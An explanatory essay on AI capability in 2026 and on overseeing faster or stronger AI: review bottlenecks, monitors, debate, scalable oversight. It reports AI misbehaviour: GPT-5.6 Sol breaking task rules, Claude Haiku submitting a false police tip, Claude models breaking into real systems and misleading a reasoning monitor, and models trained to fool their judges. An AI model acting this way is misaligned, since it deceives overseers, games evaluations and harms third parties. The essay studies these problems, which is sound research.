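Two months later, in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Aaronson picks out about a dozen besides the Unique Games proof, and thinks any of them could easily have been the result of the year in some area. One is a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, using a completely different approach from earlier methods. Several prove statements that experts already believed, so AI's strength is no longer mainly in counterexamples.

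A system that is good at only some problems can still produce many proofs if it tries enough problems, so a large number of proofs doesn't show that AI is now better at everything.

Daniel Litt, another of the nine who wrote about the unit distance problem, had described this way of working in May. Mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best AI results came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If each of the 372 problems had taken one mathematician seven years, the total would be about 2,600 years of work, or one year's work for 2,600 mathematicians. Many ordinary minds working at once could solve that many problems, which is closer to collective than to quality superintelligence.

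The mistakes were familiar too. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 because of an error with plus and minus signs, 虎嗅网 reports.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something mathematicians can share, follow and learn from. A reader of a traditional proof can in principle check every step alone, and so doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. On this view, someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis only because a computer accepted the code knows that it is true but not why.

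Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes David Hilbert's version of the older formal definition, from about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". This definition doesn't mention readers, so the 17 million lines meet it whether or not anyone ever understands them.

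Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, argues that the truth of the hypothesis is settled but that mathematicians still have an "understanding debt", because they can't apply a method to the next problem until someone knows why it works. De Toffoli and Duede could accept all of this and still deny that the code deserves to be called a proof. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "proof", but the loss De Toffoli and Duede describe is real until mathematicians understand why the method works.

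It may not last long. On the same day as the VP and VNP proofs, three computer scientists posted a fast method for a network problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson reports that the main ideas came entirely from an AI, and that the three had already checked and simplified them.

Human proofs can also take years to understand. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. The classification of the finite simple groups, which mathematicians announced as complete in 1983, is spread over hundreds of articles by about 100 authors. One part was missing until 2004, when two mathematicians supplied it in more than 1,200 pages. No referee has read the whole proof.

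## How much does a language model gain from more time?

Some of the 2026 results in mathematics came from AI systems that went through whole lists of problems, so part of their success may come from the number of attempts. Researchers can test how much this helps by giving a language model more time without changing anything else about it. If extra time brings a weak model up to the level of a strong one, the two differed in speed.

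### One long chain or many attempts

A language model can spend extra time on a longer chain of reasoning, where each step builds on the ones before. It can also make many separate attempts at the same problem, none of which uses the results of the others. A faster computer helps with both. Adding more computers mainly helps with separate attempts, because each step in a chain has to wait for the previous one to finish. Long chains are therefore closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, while many separate attempts are closer to his collective superintelligence.

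METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, relies on this distinction when it measures how long a task is. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task, because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

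Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. If it never detects its mistakes, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. It would need about 26,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A model that detected each mistake and retried that step would finish in about 111 steps on average.

AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions such as running code. They used to fail in much the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often had the knowledge and skill for single steps but struggled to string many together.

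OpenAI reported gains from both longer reasoning and repeated attempts when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. OpenAI trained o1 to write long chains of reasoning, and it solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. The new training and the long chains together gained 62 percentage points, and choosing among 1,000 answers gained 19 of the remaining 26.

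### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Researchers measure the value of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a billion, a million attempts give it about a 0.1% chance, and it would need nearly 700 million for a 50% chance.

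On a set of problems, the better model can depend on the number of attempts. Imagine ten problems and two models with these chances:

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on five problems, 0% on five | 25% | 50% |
| B | 2% on nine problems, 0% on one | 1.8% | 89% |

If B can also solve the five problems that A can solve, then A's advantage on them is speed, since B can match one attempt by A with about 35 of its own. No number of attempts would help A on the problems that only B can solve.

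Real models show some of the same unevenness. METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would mainly help with the mixed third. But METR runs each task only six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time, so some of the tasks the agent always failed may need more attempts.

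### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but someone who wants to use the answer also has to work out which attempt is correct. Choosing the most common answer doesn't work if the model usually makes the same mistake.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem with a 1% chance of success each time, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. On average, it will accept one right answer and about five wrong ones. If a right answer turns up only once in a million attempts, the checker would have to accept fewer than one in a million wrong answers for most of the answers it accepts to be right.

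Few checkers are that good, apart from those for formal proofs and perhaps thorough tests for programs. Extra attempts therefore help most in the same fields where fast practice does.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful responses more likely. AlphaZero discovered much of its chess knowledge through a form of reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether the method also gives language models new abilities or only helps them use existing abilities more reliably.

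*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The trained models resembled model A in the table, and the base models resembled model B.

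A model can guess the answer to a maths problem by luck, so the researchers also read some of the reasoning. They checked the 25 problems in one school set that the base model got right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. They also found that the base models already gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability, and concluded that current training does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did let it solve problems it could not solve before.

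ProRL, a study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reached a different conclusion a month later. They trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. By comparison, one of the programming models in Yue's study was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. After the longer training, the Nvidia model solved some kinds of problem that it had previously failed at every attempt. It improved most where it had been weakest. On some mathematics tests it still gained nothing when allowed many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

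Xumeng Wen and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, questioned the measure and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that stricter measure, reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve in mathematics. Yue's team had also checked for lucky guesses, but by hand and on a small number of problems.

The dispute is partly about what "new" means. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however tiny, so in a strict sense the base model could nearly always have written the solution. Yue and colleagues accept that random text would eventually contain it too, so they limit themselves to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. If training raises the chance of success from 2% to 50%, one attempt by the trained model succeeds as often as about 35 attempts by the base model, and a faster base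 model could make those attempts instead. If the chance started at one in a billion, the base model would need nearly 700 million attempts, so the ability is new for any practical purpose.

The evidence fits both kinds of change. Short training on familiar mathematics seems mostly to let a model succeed in fewer attempts, while longer training on unfamiliar problems seems to do more than that. None of these studies covers a model as capable as the ones behind the 2026 proofs, so they don't show how much of that success came from reinforcement learning.

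### The same hours for people and agents

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR compared people with AI agents in RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven machine learning research tasks. One task was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and the agents had the same tools.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts but gained less from each extra hour.

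The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, with only the best result counting, so the comparison doesn't show what one person would do with 32 hours in a row. Several experts probably also bring a wider range of ideas than several copies of the same model. But the experts had already caught up at eight hours. By the extra-time test, the agents' early lead on these tasks was a difference in speed, and they lacked the ability to make good use of a long day.

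Agents have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided which ideas to pursue. On tasks like those in RE-Bench, people would probably now need well over eight hours to overtake agents, but knowing which tasks agents can finish doesn't tell us how good their results would be after 32 hours.

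### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a way to track this progress. METR asks skilled people to do each task and records how long they take, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

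A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work in human hours, not how long the agent works. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes, largely because it takes fewer actions. The trend in horizons compares older models with newer ones, so it doesn't measure what one model gains from more time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The results for five of them show how fast they grew:

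| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, includes longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

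These numbers are less exact than they look, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the human times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a horizon reported as 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

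Cheating makes horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

A task's difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at visual perception.

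### Longer tasks from fewer mistakes

An agent could progress from hour-long tasks to week-long tasks by making fewer mistakes, without reaching a new level of intelligence. Suppose a task is a series of steps that each take a person ten minutes, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. An agent that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of completing between six and seven steps, or a little over an hour of human work. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, or 11.5 hours of work. At 99.9%, the figure is 693 steps, or nearly three working weeks.

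*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributed the early gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Both are improvements in quality in the everyday sense, and more speed would not produce them unless the agent could recognise its mistakes. But they don't take an agent beyond what people can do. METR builds its tasks from work that people do and measures their length in human hours, so a person with enough time could match the agent on nearly all of them. A longer horizon can therefore be strong evidence that an agent works faster, but it cannot by itself be evidence of quality superintelligence.

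### Work without an answer key

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI for METR's own researchers to use. The researchers found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

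Results from everyday work are similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

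*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the real-work horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

Part of that gap comes from how people measure the hours. METR's times are for a skilled newcomer, and a researcher who already knows the project might do the same work in a fraction of the time. Some requests at work may also be impossible for anyone. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, and they don't explain why models did badly on METR's judgement tasks.

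More time would not easily fix that weakness. A model could design a thousand tests in a day, but it would also have to recognise a good one, and models that score arguments worse than people do are likely to judge their own attempts poorly too. People still do better work on tasks that need this judgement, while models' advantage on tasks whose results can be checked reliably is mostly speed. METR has only a few judgement tasks so far, too few to predict how long people will stay ahead.

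## How hard is it to oversee an AI that is only faster?

Suppose an AI's only advantage over human experts were speed, and an expert could follow every step of its work. Its supervisors could understand all of its ideas, but it would produce far more work than they could read, and it could finish acting before they had time to react.

### How much can one reviewer catch?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem of volume. A reviewer reads a fraction *f* of the AI's work, chosen at random, and on reading a fault has a probability *q* of recognising it. The chance of catching any particular fault is *fq*. If the work contains *m* independent faults, the chance of catching at least one is

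1 − (1 − *fq*)^*m*.

Speed lowers *f*, the share of the AI's work that a reviewer can read. An AI that works 50 times as fast as an expert does 400 expert-hours of work in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who reads five times faster than experts write can cover 40 of those hours, or 10%. Even if the reviewer recognises every fault on sight (*q* = 1), they have only a 10% chance of catching any given fault. If there are 20 faults, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

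The reviewer will therefore probably discover that the AI makes mistakes, but will on average miss 18 of the 20. The table shows the results for other speeds, assuming the AI makes one mistake in every 20 expert-hours of work.

| AI's speed | Expert-hours of work per day | Share read | Faults | Faults missed, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times an expert's | 40 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 100% |
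| 50 times | 400 | 10% | 20 | 18 | 88% |
| 500 times | 4,000 | 1% | 200 | 198 | 87% |

Going from 50 to 500 times human speed hardly changes the last column, because the reviewer still reads 40 expert-hours of work a day and finds about two faults in it. The reviewer can therefore still learn which mistakes the AI commonly makes. But the chance of catching any particular fault falls from 10% to 1%, which matters a great deal if one of the faults deletes a customer database.

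The model underestimates how many faults reviewers catch when the faults share a cause, as most of the known ones in the Bun port did, because a reviewer who finds one can search for the rest. It overestimates how many they catch if reviewers get tired. A reviewer can raise *f* by skimming, but someone who reads twice as much and is half as likely to recognise each fault catches no more faults than before.

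### What happened when programmers doubled their output

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output of pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

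The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
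| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. By these percentages, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more checking in total. But the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers also approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Some of them may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, so we can infer little about *q* from these approvals.

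Even with thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern in public AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For AI-written ones, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may have caused it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at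 once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Their work had always received less review than other people's.

Some developers have given up on human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

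If people insist on checking everything, the work has to wait for them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more batches of changes, but released only 30% more software.

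Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate that extra output from AI is a poor substitute for human effort. If the two have equal weight, their estimate gives

output = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3).

When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of *X* raises it by only 26%, because every piece of work still needs a person's time.

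Review is only one of the human stages, and the researchers infer the bottleneck from the overall pattern. Much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Developers released more new apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied.

### When events outrun the reviewer

Even a reviewer who eventually reads everything may act too late, because an AI working at 50 times human speed does 50 minutes of expert work in each minute the reviewer takes to respond.

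Financial markets had this problem long before modern AI. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% down on the day. Two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

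High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

A trader could have applied the fund's rule with a calculator, but nobody could have worked out in 14 seconds how the programs were affecting each other. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, and researchers still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed.

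A slower failure occurred in Philadelphia in 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. Those 81 days include any time Anthropic took to report the tip after finding it.

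The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Anyone who had read the record of that session would probably have seen the problem at once, but the session was hard to find among all the others.

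### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to slow the AI down. In the model, the reviewer can read everything if the AI works at five times human speed instead of 50, but this gives up nine tenths of its speed. The alternative is to employ ten reviewers for each AI. Brief pauses sacrifice much less speed, and five seconds was enough in 2010, but a computer has to trigger them because a person would be too slow.

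Sampling works well for common faults. If a fraction *p* of all pieces of work are faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pieces are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. So a reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen pieces and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, whether the AI produced ten thousand pieces or ten billion. But to rule out a fault rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to read about three million pieces.

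Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest work. In the Swedish screening trial, only the mammograms that a program scored as most suspicious went to two radiologists. The danger is that the program gives a low score to something serious.

People can replay an AI's logged work at their own speed, but they still have to find the right part of the log. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The search missed some relevant records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January.

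Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person would need about 77 working years to review that many at one minute each. The wider search found no other case as serious as the first four, but replay came seven months too late for the one from January.

To prevent harm, a check has to come before the action. Most of what an AI does is easy to undo, so a supervisor could let it work at full speed and hold back only the irreversible steps, such as sending money or deleting the last copy of a file. If each approval takes two minutes, one person can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. Beyond that, requests pile up or the person starts approving them without looking. Irreversible steps are also hard to specify in advance, because submitting a false tip to the police looks much like submitting any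 other web form. And a delay defeats the purpose of some systems, such as one that defends a network against an attack in progress.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic safeguard for the company's own tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can then take as much time as they need, but sees only what the classifier has flagged.

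Only another AI can read everything a fast AI writes as quickly as it is written. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all the work and catches 80% of the mistakes, while a person independently reads a random 10% of the work and catches every mistake in it. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the mistakes, compared with 90% for the person alone. But if the AI reviewer always overlooks a kind of mistake that the first AI tends to make, only the person can catch mistakes of that kind, and the chance of catching each one is still 10%.

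The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the break-ins described above, the ones that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that examines a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the case that worried the company most. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor.

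Separate copies of that model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when they saw each result without the earlier steps. This was only one incident, but it suggests that a second copy can be a useful reviewer if it does not start from the first copy's reasoning.

### Can experts still supply the right answers?

An AI that is only faster is easier to evaluate than to supervise, because people don't have to keep up with it during a test. Experts can take as long as they need to solve a set of tasks, and researchers can then compare the AI's answers with theirs. If the AI takes an hour to do a task that takes an expert 50 hours, experts would need 2,000 hours to produce reference answers for 40 such tasks, or about five weeks for ten people. Researchers can reuse the answers to test later models, as long as they keep them out of the training data.

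The precision of the result depends on the number of tasks, not on the AI's speed. If the AI gets 90 out of 100 tasks right, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

Experts need more time to produce reference answers for longer tasks. In January 2026, METR was already estimating, rather than measuring, how long most of its longest tasks take humans. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months, and an expert will then need a year to produce a single reference answer.

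Experts could save time by checking the AI's solution instead of producing their own. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a year's work would take about ten weeks to check. But an expert who reads the AI's solution first may accept a plausible mistake, so researchers would still need some answers from experts who have not seen it.

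## How hard is it to oversee an AI that is better in kind?

A reviewer misses most of a fast AI's faults because there isn't time to read all its work. If the AI is better in kind, the reviewer may read every line and still miss them. The share of faults caught then depends on *q*, the chance that the reviewer recognises a fault on reading it. If *q* is 10%, the reviewer misses nine faults in ten, however slowly the AI works.

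Even on ordinary material, *q* can be low. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, hardly better than radiologists achieve after seeing an X-ray for a fifth of a second.

More reviewers help only if they miss different things. Three experts who each independently caught 44% of errors would together catch 82%. But if none of them has seen a certain kind of error before, the third is no more likely to recognise it than the first.

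Experts find faults largely by recognizing familiar patterns. A reviewer of unfamiliar work has few such patterns to rely on, like a chess master looking at randomly placed pieces. The reviewer may then fall back on signs such as fluent writing, which are weak evidence that the work is right.

Good work can also look wrong. Some commentators took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, and the AI judges in *SLMJury* (2026) sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition problems because of uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. However, about 60 to 65% of the best judges' errors were accepting a wrong answer.

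### Work that is easier to check than to produce

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work. This is easiest when a simple procedure can settle whether the work is right, and formal proof is the clearest case. For example, the proof checker Lean could confirm a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if no one understood it.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because there are no negative natural numbers. A theorem that involves subtraction could therefore be easier to prove than the one its author intended, and the proof would still pass every check.

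This problem arose in *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic puzzles translated into formal rules. Each puzzle has two independent translations, but both can contain the same misreading and still give the same answer. Automated checks therefore look for situations that the rules allow and the original text forbids, or the reverse, and a human expert decides the doubtful cases.

Mathematicians can fairly easily confirm that a proof states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, because the statement is short and they know it well. A proof that a power station's software is safe would be much harder to confirm, because someone would have to list everything that "safe" includes, and the proof would not reveal a missing item. Nobody knows how to write such a statement for a business plan or a research proposal.

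### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one claims that an unsafe bridge design is safe, the other only has to point to the joint that will fail, and the judge can examine that joint without understanding the rest of the bridge. This works only if false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

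*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people. AI debaters argued about technical subjects that few people know, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject.

Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Judges who heard from a single AI arguing for one answer did not improve. When the researchers combined the votes of several judges and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%. But the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and guessing would give 50%, so individual judges may have done no better than guessing even after reading a debate.

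AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the study, weaker models judged a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems using a critic's comments. In three of the five pairs of models, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with the critic's comments, and both conditions held. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims without checking them.

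Having two AIs argue may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that these judges did 6.3 percentage points better when the AIs worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing. Stronger judges did about three points worse when the AIs worked together.

These studies mostly test gaps in knowledge or skill. Someone who has never heard of mirror life can read about it in a library, so by the extra-time test the debaters' advantage over Carro's judges was one of speed. The results don't show what would happen if the decisive objection depended on a concept the judge couldn't learn in time.

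### Training an AI to satisfy its judge

A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward in training, which teaches the AI to produce whatever the judge accepts, including work with faults the judge overlooks. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems with other models as judges. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. One of the better judges accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training an AI on a reviewer's verdicts can therefore lower *q*.

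Debate can slow this down. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the reward.) With the judge alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered

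(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6),

or about 45% of the difference. This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers.

### Chess with dishonest advisers

A supervisor who relies on smarter AIs is in a similar position to a weak chess player with strong advisers. In 2023, volunteers on the forum LessWrong played two games of "Deception Chess". In each, a weak player played against a computer with advice from three stronger human players. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose.

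In the first game, the player was rated roughly 850 and the advisers about 1550, a gap at which the player would expect to score less than 2% against any of them. The player beat the computer without working out which adviser to trust, and afterwards put a 70% chance on one of the liars being the honest adviser.

The liars gave mostly good advice early on to win trust. One talked the player out of a poor move that the honest adviser had suggested by mistake. Later, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but the player refused because it looked suspicious.

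In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. One of the liars suggested capturing a rook, which would let the opponent take the player's queen. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. The player, who was running out of time, took the rook and lost.

The organiser noticed that the advisers in the second game could discuss little beyond the next move or two, because the player could not follow. They argued from general principles instead, which a liar can do as well as an honest adviser. Two games are far too few to measure the effect of the gap, especially since the second player was confused about chess notation and thought there was only one liar. But they illustrate how debate could fail if the judge cannot follow the details that would expose a lie.

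### How success falls as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used language models to measure how the gap in ability between an overseer and the AI it oversees affects oversight. The models played four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent or detect its deception. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role and compared these ratings with the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

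They used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so four stages with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 66% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points.

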